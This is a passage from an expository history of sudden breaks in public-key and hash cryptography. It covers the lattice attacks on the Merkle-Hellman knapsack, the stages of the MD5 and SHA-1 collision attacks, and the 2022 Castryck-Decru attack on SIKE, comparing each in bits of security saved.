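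The algorithm stops when no pair qualifies for a swap. It cannot run for long, because each swap shrinks a whole number, calculated from the lengths, by more than a quarter, and that number never falls below one. In two dimensions, the algorithm is roughly the repeated subtraction that turned (26, 27) and (15, 16) into (3, 1) and (−2, 3).

In *d* dimensions, the first vector on the final list is at most 2^((*d*−1)/2) times as long as the shortest one in the lattice. This factor is less than six in six dimensions but about 10^15 in 101 dimensions. In practice, LLL does much better than this guarantee.

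Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, saw that LLL could find Shamir's *k*s. The small differences between products are whole-number combinations of vectors that anyone can write down from the public key. With the first three toy weights,

10 × (51, 58) − 15 × (34, 0) − 17 × (0, 34) = (0, 2).

The resulting vector is very short, and the multipliers 10, 15 and 17 are the *k*s, so an attacker who looks for short vectors also finds the trapdoor. (The attacker adds another coordinate to record the first multiplier.)

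Adleman programmed an attack on an Apple II, a home computer, and brought it to the Crypto '82 conference that August. Diffie, who chaired the session, describes it in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (1988). The computer had been given a challenge on the first night. At the end of the session, someone copied the numbers from its screen onto a transparency and placed them beside the answer from a sealed envelope. They were identical. Hellman, who was in the audience, stood up and conceded.

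### The second prize

The scheme also had a stronger version, in which the owner disguises the easy list as many times as desired, using a new multiplier and a larger modulus each time. Hellman said he had always recommended doing it more than once. Merkle paid Shamir the $100 and offered $1,000 to anyone who could break this iterated version.

Adleman was already working on breaking the iterated cryptosystem in *On Breaking the Iterated Merkle-Hellman Public-Key Cryptosystem* (1982). In the summer of 1984, Ernest Brickell claimed the prize by breaking a key with 100 weights and forty rounds of disguise in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer. Extra rounds weaken the pattern of nearly equal fractions but leave enough of it for lattice reduction to find.

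The two prizes show that the inventor still trusted the basic idea after its simplest form had been broken. They are weak evidence of what experts believed, though, because $1,000 is a small stake. Somebody who saw a one-in-ten chance of losing it would expect to pay only $100, a low price for years of testing. Odlyzko recalls that other experts had been suspicious of knapsacks from the start. After Crypto '82, Diffie advised against trusting knapsacks with anything valuable until somebody had a much deeper theory of how they worked. Gina Kolata (1982), in a *Science* article reposted on Usenet as *Knapsack Code Broken*, reported rumours that the US National Security Agency had never considered such codes secure. An informed source told her that AT&T had dropped plans for one on the agency's advice.

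### Reading the message without the trapdoor

All these attacks undo the disguise. In 1983 Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko found one that instead recovers the message directly, so it also works on lists that never had a trapdoor. Brickell found another such attack at about the same time.

For the toy message, the attacker writes down one vector for each public weight and one for the intercepted total:

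- (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −34)
- (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −51)
- (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −58)
- (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, −55)
- (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −22)
- (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 131)

Adding the second, third, fifth and last vectors on the list gives (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The last coordinate is zero because the second, third and fifth weights add up to 131, and the other coordinates are the message. This vector has a length of about 1.7, while those on the list range from 22 to 131. Apart from its negative, no other vector in the lattice is as short, so anyone who finds the shortest vector can read the message.

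This works only if the lattice has no shorter vector that means nothing. Lagarias and Odlyzko, in *Solving Low-Density Subset Sum Problems*, measure the danger by the density of a list, which is the number of weights divided by the number of bits in the largest one. The argument is a count:

1. At most half the bits of the message are ones, since otherwise the attacker can look for the weights that the sender left out. The message vector is therefore no longer than √(*n*/2).
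2. The number of whole-number vectors that short is at most about 2^(1.547*n*).
3. If the weights are random numbers of *βn* bits, each of these vectors has a chance of roughly 1 in 2^(*βn*) of being in the lattice.
4. When *β* is greater than 1.547, the expected number of false vectors shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The density is 1/*β*, so the threshold is about 0.645.

Coster, Joux and colleagues (1992), in *Improved Low-Density Subset Sum Algorithms*, raised the threshold to 0.94. One way to do this is to shift the lattice by half a unit, so that the message's zeros and ones become −½ and +½. For 100 weights, this reduces the maximum length of the message vector from 7.1 to 5, and a sphere of that smaller radius contains fewer false vectors.

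A standard Merkle–Hellman key has 100 weights of 200 bits, so its density is 0.5, which is below both thresholds. Each additional round of disguise lowers the density further, because the new modulus has to be larger than the sum of all the current weights, which typically adds between five and six bits to every weight. Forty rounds would add more than 200 bits to each weight and bring the density below 0.25, so adding rounds to protect against one attack makes the key more vulnerable to the other.

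Both thresholds assume that the attacker can find the shortest vector. With LLL alone, Lagarias and Odlyzko could prove success only for densities below about 1/*n*, which for 100 weights means weights about 10,000 bits long. Their experiments suggested that LLL also works at much higher densities. Odlyzko concluded that designers of knapsack schemes should assume attackers can find shortest vectors.

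### The size of the jump

Before Shamir's attack, a 100-weight key had about 50 bits of security. Sorting the sums adds several more, depending on what counts as a step. The work needed afterwards depends on the version of the attack. Trying all 75 million sets of five weights, with LLL in place of Lenstra's slower method, would take around 2^44 operations, only six bits less. At this key size, the proof that the attack runs in polynomial time had little practical significance by itself.

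Odlyzko describes a practical shortcut that uses slightly more weights and requires only that their secrets come from the smaller half of the list. Six weights are enough for a standard key, and six chosen at random all qualify about one time in 75. Lagarias and Odlyzko's limit on LLL's running time, with constant factors left out, gives about half a million arithmetic operations per attempt, so 75 attempts take about 2^25 operations. By this rough estimate, the saving is 25 bits, or 37 years of hardware progress at 18 months per doubling.

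With 200 weights, the general method would need 2^100 steps and the attack only about 2^26 operations, a saving of 74 bits, or 111 years. On AI Impacts' scale, the attack counts as a moderate discontinuity for the shorter key and a large one for the longer key. Because the attack takes polynomial time, a longer key hardly helps the owner.

Brickell's computation against the iterated scheme took an hour on a Cray-1, which carried out roughly a hundred million operations a second, so it used about 2^38 operations. That is 12 bits less than 2^50, even though this version had forty layers of extra protection.

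The basic scheme was broken suddenly. According to Kolata, Shamir had been trying for years and found the method on 20 April 1982, about a year after *Science* had reported on Lenstra's algorithm. (Diffie dates the announcement to March.) Hellman told Kolata that he and his colleagues had looked at similar approaches but hadn't got them to work, and that Shamir knew more about integer programming. Others were getting close. Odlyzko says two groups, Eier and Lagger in Austria and Desmedt, Vandewalle and Govaerts in Belgium, made many of the crucial observations before Shamir's attack.

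The other knapsack systems took another two years to break. At first it seemed possible to repair the scheme by choosing keys more carefully, and Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories thought he could avoid the attack by picking a better multiplier and modulus. He soon learned that Shamir's approach applied much more broadly. Shamir had predicted an "infinite game" of new variations and attacks.

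### What happened to the general problem

In August 1982 *Scientific American* reported that Shamir had solved the knapsack problem. Lenstra wrote his article partly to correct this. Shamir had solved a special kind of knapsack built for cryptography. The general problem, subset-sum, is still NP-complete, and Lenstra's own algorithm would be slower on it than trying all 2^*n* subsets. The low-density attack also works on lists that aren't disguised, but only if their weights are large.

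Researchers have since found faster algorithms for random lists of weights, which are closer to what an eavesdropper would face if the disguise were perfect. *Faster Exact Algorithms for Equal-Subset-Sum* (2026) gives the best running time for them as about 2^(0.283*n*), or about 2^28 steps for 100 weights. Even a perfect disguise would therefore no longer protect a key of that size, but the running time is still exponential, so the owner could restore security by using a longer list.

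For the hardest lists, no one improved on the exponent of *n*/2 from 1974 until October 2026, when OpenAI published a method that takes 2^(0.49*n) steps. Li and Ye (2026), in *Subset Sum via Partial Match*, independently beat the old exponent with a different method. Ignoring constant factors, OpenAI's method halves the number of steps for a list of 100 numbers, and Li and Ye's reduces it by less than 0.1%.

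## MD5 and SHA-1: hash functions that failed in stages

Shamir's attack ended trust in the basic knapsack scheme within months. MD5 and SHA-1, the most widely used hash functions of the 1990s, took much longer to fail. Cryptographers warned against MD5 for eight years before anybody produced two files with the same digest, and then a Chinese team did it with about an hour of computing. In 2005 the same team found a theoretical attack that reduced SHA-1's security by eleven bits, but nobody published two colliding files until 2017.

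### Collisions and the birthday bound

A collision is a pair of different files with the same digest. MD5 digests have 128 bits and SHA-1 digests have 160. An attacker can always search for a collision by hashing many random files and comparing the digests. This takes fewer files than one might expect, for the same reason that 23 people have an even chance of including two with the same birthday. They form 253 pairs, any of which could match. With MD5, 2^64 files form about 2^127 pairs, and each pair of digests matches with a probability of 2^−128, so a search of roughly this size has a good chance of success. For digests of *n* bits, the average search takes about 1.25 × 2^(*n*/2) hash computations. This limit, called the birthday bound, gives MD5 64 bits of security against collisions and SHA-1 80.

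Finding a file that matches a given digest is much harder than finding any two files that match each other. You would have to ask 253 people to have an even chance of finding one with a particular birthday, compared with 23 to find two who share a birthday. For MD5, the search grows from 2^64 files to about 2^128. Robshaw (1996) explained in *On Recent Results for MD2, MD4 and MD5* that a forger who can find collisions has to prepare both files, get somebody to sign the harmless one and move the signature to the other. Signatures on older documents stay safe because the forger had no part in writing them, and tables of hashed passwords stay safe because finding collisions doesn't help anyone work backwards from a digest.

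### Inside the two functions

MD5 and SHA-1 both process a file in blocks of 512 bits. They keep a running summary called the chaining value, which starts at a value fixed in the standard. A compression function mixes each block into the chaining value, and the value after the last block is the digest. If two files reach the same chaining value and are identical from then on, their digests match. An attacker therefore only has to make a block or two collide.

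MD5's compression function splits the block into 16 words of 32 bits and the chaining value into four registers, A, B, C and D. It then carries out 64 steps, in four rounds that each use every message word once. A typical step replaces A with

B + ((A + *f*(B, C, D) + *X* + *K*) rotated left by *s* places).

*X* is a message word, while *K* and *s* are constants that vary from step to step. The additions drop anything beyond 32 bits. The function *f* works on one bit position at a time. In the first round, it takes the bit from C wherever B has a 1, and from D wherever B has a 0.

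SHA-1 has five registers and 80 steps. It expands the 16 message words into 80 instead of using each one several times. It makes each new word by combining four earlier ones and rotating the result by one bit, so changing a single bit of the message affects many later steps.

### Eight years of warnings

Ron Rivest published MD5 in 1992 as a stronger successor to his MD4. The next year, Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found a pseudo-collision, in which the same block gives the same result from two different chaining values. A forger can't use this, because every real MD5 computation starts from the same fixed value. But the standard argument that a good compression function makes a good hash function no longer applied to MD5.

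Dobbertin (1996), in *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack*, came much closer. He found two different blocks that give the same result from the same chaining value. They differ only in the fifteenth word, by 512, and MD5 uses that word in steps 15, 26, 36 and 51. He looked for register contents that would make the difference introduced at step 15 cancel out at step 26, and the one introduced at step 36 cancel out at step 51. He then had to join the two stretches of steps. The search took about ten hours on a Pentium PC.

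The remaining obstacle was that Dobbertin's blocks started from a chaining value he had to find by calculating backwards, rather than from the one in the standard. He expected that hard work would overcome this and advised against putting MD5 into new signature schemes. Robshaw, who worked for Rivest's company, gave similar advice that November. Dobbertin's methods already produced MD4 collisions in about a minute and had carried over to MD5 surprisingly fast, so Robshaw thought it prudent to expect full collisions soon, though they took another eight years.

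### Wang's method

On 16 August 2004, in *MD5 collisions?*, Rescorla (2004) alerted a cryptography mailing list to a new paper of a few pages, *Collisions for Hash Functions MD4, MD5, HAVAL-128 and RIPEMD* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2004). The paper contained two pairs of colliding messages for MD5, which anybody could check by hashing them, and collisions for the other three functions. For MD5, an IBM P690 server found the first half of a colliding pair in about an hour and the second half in between 15 seconds and five minutes. The attack worked from any chaining value, including the standard one that had stopped Dobbertin. For MD4, the calculation was short enough to do by hand.

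The method follows two messages through the function side by side and controls how they differ:

1. Choose a difference. Each MD5 message has 1,024 bits, or two blocks, and the two messages of a pair differ in only six of them. Four of the six are the top bit of a word. Changing a top bit amounts to adding 2^31, and two such changes cancel out, because they add up to 2^32 and the function drops anything that large.
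2. Write down a differential path, which is a list of the register bits that should differ after each step.
3. Work out the conditions for staying on the path. Suppose that the two computations have different bits at some position in C, but the same bits in B and D. In the first round, the difference passes through *f* if the bit in B is 1 and disappears if it is 0. If the path needs it to disappear, the bit in B must be 0. A random message satisfies a condition like this half the time, so each one doubles the expected number of attempts.
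4. Modify the message to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Each of the first 16 steps uses a new message word, so the attacker can decide what the register should contain and solve for the word. On a dial numbered 0 to 15, for example, if the rest of the step adds up to 9 and the register has to become 4, the word must be 11, because 9 + 11 = 20 goes once round the dial and ends at 4. Later steps depend on the same 16 words, but small compensating changes can still satisfy a few more conditions.
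5. Try many such messages until the remaining conditions hold by chance.
6. Repeat the process for a second block. The first pair of blocks leaves a small, known difference in the chaining value, and the second pair cancels it.

Wang's team worked out the differential path for MD5 by hand. After message modification, their attack still needed about 2^37 attempts. Dobbertin had also tracked differences, but he needed them to disappear within a single block.

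Others soon made the attack faster. In March 2005, Financial Cryptography's *How to Break MD5 and Other Hash Functions* reported that the Czech cryptographer Vlastimil Klima, who had been trying to reverse-engineer the team's results, could find a collision in eight hours on a laptop. By 2009, a collision took only about 2^16 MD5 computations. In a chart comparing collision attacks, Stevens, Karpman and colleagues put the time for an MD5 collision at 30 seconds on one smartphone.

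### A forged certificate authority

The first colliding MD5 messages were meaningless strings. A forger can put the same text before and after them, but the two resulting files differ only in a few random-looking bits. That difference can be enough to make a forgery work in file formats that allow hidden content, since a document can contain two pictures and display one or the other depending on those bits.

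A chosen-prefix collision is more dangerous because the forger can start with two different texts, such as certificates for two different names, and calculate extra blocks to append to each so that the digests match. Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published the first such attack on MD5 in 2007.

In 2008 they and four others used it to attack the certificates that browsers rely on to recognise secure websites. Companies called certificate authorities sign these, and some still used MD5. The team prepared two certificates with the same digest, one for an ordinary website and one that made its holder a certificate authority. A real authority signed the first, and its signature was equally valid for the second. With that, the team could have issued certificates for any website, and browsers would have accepted them. The computation took about 2^49 MD5 computations on 200 PlayStation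 3 games consoles. (Four years later, investigators found that the spy software Flame had used a secret attack of the same kind.)

### SHA-1 loses eleven bits

NIST published SHA-1 in 1995 to repair a 1993 version, now called SHA-0. The only change was to add the one-place rotation when stretching the message. Robshaw wrote in 1996 that outsiders didn't know what the fault in SHA-0 had been. Attacks on SHA-0 began to appear the following year.

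The attack on SHA-0 used local collisions. Changing one bit in one message word disturbs the registers, and suitable changes in the next five words cancel the disturbance within six steps. SHA-1 allows local collisions too, but the attacker cannot place them freely. The rule that expands 16 message words into 80 also determines where they occur, and the rotation SHA-1 adds to that rule makes them much more numerous. The last three rounds contain 27 of them, each with about a one in eight chance of succeeding. The chance that all 27 succeed is about 2^−81, so a birthday search takes less work.

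Earlier researchers had placed three further restrictions on the pattern of local collisions, such as requiring every local collision to finish by the last step. Every pattern they found for the full 80 steps had too many local collisions. Wang, Yin and Yu (2005), in *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1*, dropped all three restrictions and found patterns with as few as 25. Dropping the restrictions created contradictions in the first 16 steps, but the attacker can choose the contents of the registers in those steps, so the team built a very irregular path through them. They used a second block to cancel the difference left at the end of the first.

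After message modification, 70 conditions remained. Checking three of them early takes about two SHA-1 computations per attempt, and the other 67 have to hold by chance, so the first block takes about 2 × 2^67 = 2^68 computations. The second block takes the same, for a total of 2^69. The team could not run the full attack, but it tested the method on SHA-1 reduced to 58 steps and found a real collision in fewer than 2^33 computations.

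The security writer Bruce Schneier reported the result in *SHA-1 Broken* in February 2005 and considered SHA-1 finished for digital signatures. The break was theoretical by the definitions used here, though perhaps not for everyone. EFF's 1998 machine would have needed about 210 years for 2^69 DES key tests. If hardware performance doubled every 18 months, a 2005 machine built for the same money would have needed about eight years. Assuming a SHA-1 computation takes ten times as much circuitry as a key test, a machine that found a collision within a year might have cost around $20 million, which an intelligence agency could have paid but no university would have.

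### Twelve years to the first SHA-1 collision

Over the next few years, academic teams produced collisions for versions of SHA-1 shortened to 64 steps (2^35 work), 70 steps (2^44), 73 steps (2^50.7) and, in 2011, 75 steps (2^57.7). In 2013 Stevens estimated that a collision for all 80 steps would take 2^61 work, using a method that calculates the best achievable chance of success exactly instead of adding up separate local collisions. In 2015 he and two colleagues found a collision in the full compression function, using starting values they chose themselves, in about ten days on 64 graphics chips. This put SHA-1 at roughly the stage MD5 had reached in the mid-1990s.

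Researchers at Google and a research institute in Amsterdam produced the first collision for the complete function in February 2017. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) describes two PDF files with the same digest but different visible contents. The first pair of blocks took about 3,600 core-years on Google's ordinary processors, or about 6,500 including a second solution the team computed for that pair. The second pair took around 100 years of graphics-chip time. The total work was equivalent to about 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations, over 100,000 times fewer than a birthday search would need. Renting the graphics chips from Amazon would have cost $560,000 at the standard price, or $110,000 for someone willing to wait for spare capacity.

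As with EFF's DES machine, the recorded effort partly reflects luck. The search for the second pair ended after 40% of the expected number of partial solutions. The team thinks the same attack could have taken anywhere from 2^62.3 to 2^65.1.

When Wang's group announced an improved attack in August 2005, Schneier (2005) remarked in *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* that writing working software would reveal hidden problems and improvements. Researchers later found both. The second pair of blocks was much harder to construct than the literature suggested, and at one point a set of equations with no solution threatened to end the project. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), Leurent and Peyrin cut the computation needed for the search by a factor of about eleven on the same type of graphics chip, mainly by getting more use out of each partial solution. They estimated that an ordinary collision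 would cost $11,000.

They also carried out the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1. The computation took two months on 900 rented gaming chips and cost $75,000, partly because they lost time on preparation and chip prices were high. They estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000. They reduced the estimated work for this kind of attack to 2^63.4, from 2^77.1 in 2013 and 2^67.1 in 2019. To demonstrate the danger, they made two keys for the email encryption program PGP, one in a victim's name and one in an attacker's. Because the two keys had the same SHA-1 digest, anyone who signed that digest to vouch for the attacker's key also vouched for the one in the victim's name.

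### The two records compared

The table shows the bits of security of both functions against ordinary collisions, according to the best published attacks by human researchers. (AI systems have since found improvements on SHA-1.)

| Year | MD5 | SHA-1 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 64 | – | Pseudo-collision for MD5 |
| 1996 | 64 | 80 | Dobbertin's collision in MD5's compression function |
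| 2004 | 37 | 80 | First MD5 collisions |
| 2005 | 32 | 69 | Wang's attack on SHA-1 |
| 2009 | 16 | 69 | Faster MD5 attack |
| 2013 | 16 | 61 | New estimate for SHA-1, equal to 64.7 on graphics chips |
| 2017 | 16 | 61 | First SHA-1 collision, using 63.1 bits of work |
| 2020 | 16 | 61.2 on graphics chips | Leurent and Peyrin's improvement |

Attacks on SHA-1 improved between 2013 and 2020, but the last figures barely show it because of their units. An attack's work is measured as the number of SHA-1 computations the same hardware could do in the same time. Graphics chips are much better at plain SHA-1 than at the complicated attack, so the attack appears to take more work on them even though it finishes sooner. Stevens and two colleagues had found this with an attack on 76 steps of SHA-1. It came to 2^49.1 on an ordinary processor and 2^50.25 on a graphics chip, but the processor would have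 needed about 150 days and the chip needed little more than four. When measured only on graphics chips, the figure for the full function fell from 2^64.7 to 2^61.2.

The work needed to find a collision in MD5 suddenly fell by 27 bits in 2004, equivalent to about 40 years of hardware progress at 18 months per doubling. For SHA-1, it fell by 11 bits in 2005, or 16 years. Both are moderate discontinuities on AI Impacts' scale. But the MD5 attack needed only 37 bits of work, which one server could do in an hour, while the SHA-1 attack still needed 69, which nobody in public research could attempt.

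The MD5 figures also don't show the warnings. The best known attack on the whole function stayed at 64 bits from 1992 to 2004, then dropped sharply. Anyone who had read Dobbertin or Robshaw would have expected the drop, though not its date. For the compression function alone, it came in 1996, with an attack that took ten hours on a Pentium. That is enough time for very roughly 2^32 MD5 computations, so about half of the 64 bits had already gone. The attack did not yet start from the initial value that MD5 specifies, and partial results of this kind don't appear in a count of bits until somebody completes them.

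The 2005 announcement about SHA-1 was a surprise. The year before, Lenstra had still expected its 80 bits to hold for the foreseeable future. After 2005, progress became fairly predictable. In 2012 Schneier published a forecast, based on Stevens's estimate and Moore's law, that a collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. The forecast implies a cost of about $280,000 in 2017, between the two rental prices for the actual computation.

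Between 2005 and 2017, better mathematics reduced the work of finding a SHA-1 collision by about six bits, from 2^69 to 2^63.1. Cheaper hardware contributed between five and nine bits over the same twelve years, depending on how quickly computing power per dollar doubled. Hardware therefore contributed about as much as ideas to the practical break of SHA-1, whereas the 2004 break of MD5 came almost entirely from one team's ideas.

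Those ideas were much the same in both cases, but the results depended on details of the target. The clearest example is SHA-0, which differs from SHA-1 by one rotation. By 2017 the best attack on SHA-0 took 2^33.6 work, compared with an estimated 2^61 for SHA-1. The rotation added about 27 bits of security, as much as MD5 lost in August 2004.

### Still in use

Certificate authorities and software developers should have stopped signing with MD5 long before anyone found a collision. A certificate authority was still using it in 2008, twelve years after Dobbertin's warning and four years after Wang's collisions, when it signed the certificate that made that year's forgery possible. In January 2017 Oracle was still telling Java developers to stop signing their programs with MD5.

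NIST acted earlier on SHA-1, deprecating it in 2011 and banning it from digital signatures at the end of 2013, more than three years before the first collision. Many companies waited for more tangible evidence. According to Stevens and colleagues, the 2015 result on the compression function had an almost immediate effect. The industry body that sets rules for certificates had been considering a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates through 2016, and the proposal's sponsors withdrew it.

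Browsers had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates by 2020, but Leurent and Peyrin found the function still in use in many other places. About 17% of SSH servers, which administrators log into remotely, and 3% of the million most popular websites used it to sign the opening exchange of a connection. It also protected the address records of 18% of top-level internet domains, and the older branch of the main free PGP program still used it by default. Some of these uses were in no immediate danger. An attacker trying to forge the opening of a connection, for example, would have to compute a chosen-prefix collision before the connection timed out, usually within seconds. Leurent and Peyrin attribute the slow retirement to the cost of switching, the difficulty of exploiting ordinary collisions, and the long time it took for anyone to produce an actual collision.

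## SIKE and the attack of July 2022

On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its post-quantum competition. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, posted the first published attack on SIKE's recommended keys, with a program that recovered even the largest of them in under a day. By contrast, the first attack on the whole of SHA-1 required too much computation to run, and twelve years passed before anyone published a collision.

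SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation) lets two strangers agree on a secret key. Its developers worked at Amazon, Texas Instruments, the University of Waterloo and several other places, according to Microsoft's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Team SIDH / SIKE*. SIKE had short keys but needed much more computation than its rivals. It is built on SIDH, an older protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo introduced in 2011. Anyone who can break SIDH can also break SIKE.

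### Elliptic curves and isogenies

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *x*. As in RSA, cryptographers work with remainders. Modulo 11, this equation has eleven solutions. One is (5, 3), because 3² = 9 and 5³ + 5 = 130 both leave a remainder of 9. The curve also has an extra point that acts as zero, which brings the total to twelve points.

To add two points, one draws the line through them, finds where it meets the curve again, and changes the sign of *y* there. The points (5, 3) and (7, 3) lie on the line *y* = 3, which also meets the curve at (10, 3). Their sum is (10, −3), which is (10, 8) modulo 11.

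An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that preserves addition. For example, one isogeny takes (*x*, *y*) to

(*y*²/*x*², *y*(1 − *x*²)/*x*²),

which is a point on *y*² = *x*³ + 7*x*. It sends (5, 3) to (3, 9), (7, 3) to (4, 2) and their sum, (10, 8), to (9, 0). On the new curve (3, 9) + (4, 2) is also (9, 0), so adding before the map gives the same result as adding after it.

This isogeny sends two points to zero: (0, 0) and the starting curve's own zero. These two points are its kernel, and the number of points in the kernel is its degree, so its degree is 2. Anyone who knows the kernel can work out the isogeny. Applying one isogeny after another multiplies their degrees, so three isogenies of degree 3 combine into one of degree 27.

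### Two walks that have to meet

SIKE uses a family called supersingular curves. For a prime *p* there are about *p*/12 of them. SIKEp434, the smallest version meant for real use, has *p* = 2^216 × 3^137 − 1, which gives about 2^430 curves. Each has three isogenies of degree 2 leading out of it and four of degree 3. The curves and isogenies form a huge, tangled network, and the secret keys are walks through it:

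1. Alice picks a secret number that determines a walk of 216 steps of degree 2 from a public starting curve. Bob picks one that determines a walk of 137 steps of degree 3.
2. Each publishes the curve at the end of the walk.
3. Alice repeats her walk from Bob's curve, and Bob repeats his from Alice's. They arrive at the same curve and calculate a shared key from it.

Alice needs more than Bob's curve to repeat her walk, because her directions refer to points on the starting curve. Two public points on that curve, *P* and *Q*, give zero when multiplied by 2^216. Her secret number *a* determines the point *P* + *aQ*, which generates the kernel of her whole walk. On Bob's curve she needs the image of that point under φ, Bob's secret isogeny. Since isogenies preserve addition, the image is φ(*P*) + *a*φ(*Q*). Bob therefore publishes φ(*P*) and φ(*Q*), so Alice can compute the image and repeat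 her walk without learning φ. She publishes two points for him in the same way.

Torsion points are points that give zero when multiplied by some fixed number. Every point that gives zero when multiplied by 2^216 is a combination of *P* and *Q*, so the two published images reveal where φ sends all 2^432 of them. Pope (2022) notes in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* that this extra information had worried researchers since SIDH appeared.

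### The attack that everyone expected

Bob could have taken about 2^217 different walks. An attacker can avoid trying them all by working from both ends, as with the knapsack, and looking for a curve that is half a walk away from both the starting curve and Bob's curve. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) gives the number of steps in this earlier attack as about *p*^(1/4), or 2^108 for SIKEp434.

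The attacker would also need about 2^108 units of storage, far more than exists on Earth. If the attacker can store only *w* items, the best method takes about 2.5 × *p*^(3/8)/√*w* steps, each of which computes an isogeny half as long as a secret walk. In the 2021 paper *The Case for SIKE*, Costello, a member of the SIKE team, put the security of SIKEp434 at 133 bits against an attacker with 2^64 units of storage.

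This estimate had become more favourable over the years. Jao and De Feo had originally ignored the storage the search would need. After other researchers pointed out how much this mattered, the SIKE team shortened the prime in its smallest version from 503 bits to 434. The scheme's main attraction was that quantum computers barely helped with the search.

### How to test part of a guess

A combination lock with 137 dials and three positions on each has 3^137 settings, but if each dial clicked in the right position, a thief would need at most 411 tries. Castryck and Decru found a calculation that works like the click, because it tests a guess at the first few steps of Bob's walk without knowing the rest.

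Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that multiplying Alice's torsion points by 64 gives zero and that Bob has three steps left after the part the attacker is guessing. If the guess is right, an isogeny of degree 27 leads from the guessed curve to Bob's public curve and sends the torsion points to the images he published. The attacker tests whether one exists:

1. Construct another isogeny from the guessed curve, of degree 64 − 27 = 37. It leads to some new curve, *C*.
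2. Combine *C* with Bob's public curve. A pair of points, one from each, counts as a single point on a two-dimensional surface, called the product of the two curves.
3. For each torsion point on the guessed curve, pair its image on *C* with its image on Bob's curve. The attacker can calculate the former and gets the latter from Bob's public key. These pairs form the kernel of a map out of the surface.
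4. Follow that map in six small steps, since 64 = 2^6. The first step usually glues the two curves into a surface that is no longer a product, and the next ones lead to other surfaces.
5. Check whether the last surface splits into a product of two curves again. If it does, the guess was right.

The split follows from a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, in work unrelated to cryptography, and that cryptographers did not use for 25 years. Kani's map resembles the matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (−*b*, *a*), but has isogenies in place of the numbers. Multiplying the number matrix by its transpose gives *a*² + *b*² times the identity matrix, because the other terms cancel. Each isogeny has a dual that goes in the opposite direction, and applying one after the other multiplies every point by the isogeny's degree. The degrees 27 and 37 therefore take the place of *a*² and *b*², and add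 up to 64.

That total makes the attack possible. The attacker doesn't know the isogeny of degree 27, only what it does to points that become zero when multiplied by 64. Every pair in the kernel of the combined map consists of such points, so the attacker can write down the kernel and compute the map even though the isogeny is secret.

A wrong guess almost never passes. Sutherland (2023), in *Breaking post-quantum cryptography with arithmetic geometry*, counts roughly *p*³/2880 surfaces of the relevant kind, of which about *p*²/288 are products. If a wrong guess leads to a random surface, it lands on a product with a probability of about 10/*p*, or 2^−430 for SIKEp434. (The original attack relied on this assumption without a proof.)

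Once the attacker knows one step, the same test works on the next. Each step has three possibilities, so it takes at most two tests, and five thirds on average. In SIKEp434 the attacker has to guess the first two steps together, which takes up to nine tests. Pope's formula gives an average of about 230 tests for the whole key.

### What the starting curve contributed

The attacker still has to construct the extra isogeny, which had degree 37 in the example. In the real attack, its degree is more than 200 bits long, and constructing the isogeny is usually impractical if the degree has a large prime factor.

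SIKE's starting curve made it easy to construct isogenies of certain degrees. The first version started from *y*² = *x*³ + *x*. The number system SIKE uses contains a square root of −1, written *i*, and the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (−*x*, *iy*) takes each point on the curve to another point on it. Applying the map twice gives (*x*, −*y*), the negative of the original point, so the map behaves like a square root of −1. For example, the map that adds six times the new point to the original one is an isogeny of degree 1² + 6² = 37. Later versions of SIKE started from a neighbouring curve that allowed a similar construction.

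The shortcut requires a degree of the form *u*² + 4*v*². Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, estimates that the chance of a suitable degree is about one in √*a*, where *a* is the number of steps in Alice's walk. If the degree is unsuitable, the attacker can change it by guessing more steps at once. For SIKEp751, the largest version, the attacker must guess the first six steps together, which can take up to 729 tests.

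### Running times

The original program used Magma, commercial mathematics software that many cryptographers couldn't get. Pope and several volunteers rewrote it within days for SageMath, which is free. One early version was very slow because SageMath checked thousands of times in a single run whether *p* was prime. After they fixed this and found better formulas for the surfaces, their program was faster than the original. The table gives times on a single processor core. $IKEp217 is a smaller challenge for which Microsoft offered $50,000 in 2021.

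| Version | Bits before | Original program, 30 July | Bits after | SageMath program, 8 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $IKEp217 | under 64 | 6 minutes | 40 | 2 minutes |
| SIKEp434 | 133 | 62 minutes | 43 | 10 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 158 | 2 h 19 min | 44 | 15 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 199 | 8 h 15 min | 46 | 25 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 251 | 20 h 37 min | 47 | 1–2 hours |

For the four full versions, the "before" figures are Costello's for 2^64 units of storage, with each isogeny in the search counted as one step. In the "after" figures, each clock cycle of the original program counts as one step, and the processor speed is assumed to be 2.6 GHz, as on the laptop in Pope's tests.

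By this count, the attack saved 90 bits on SIKEp434 and 204 on SIKEp751, equivalent to 135 and 306 years of hardware progress at 18 months per doubling. Both are large discontinuities on AI Impacts' scale. The mismatch in units makes these figures too low, because an isogeny takes far more than one clock cycle. If an isogeny took a million cycles, each saving would grow by 20 bits. Giving the earlier attacker 2^96 units of storage would reduce each saving by 16 bits, but 2^96 is tens of thousands of times the 2^80 units that Costello considered beyond the world's capacity.

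The saving grows with key length because the old attack took exponential time and the new one takes polynomial time. According to Sutherland's 2023 talk, further improvements cut the time needed to break SIKEp434 to less than a minute and SIKEp751 to less than an hour. For SIKEp434, these improvements add only about six bits to the saving.

### A planned repair fails

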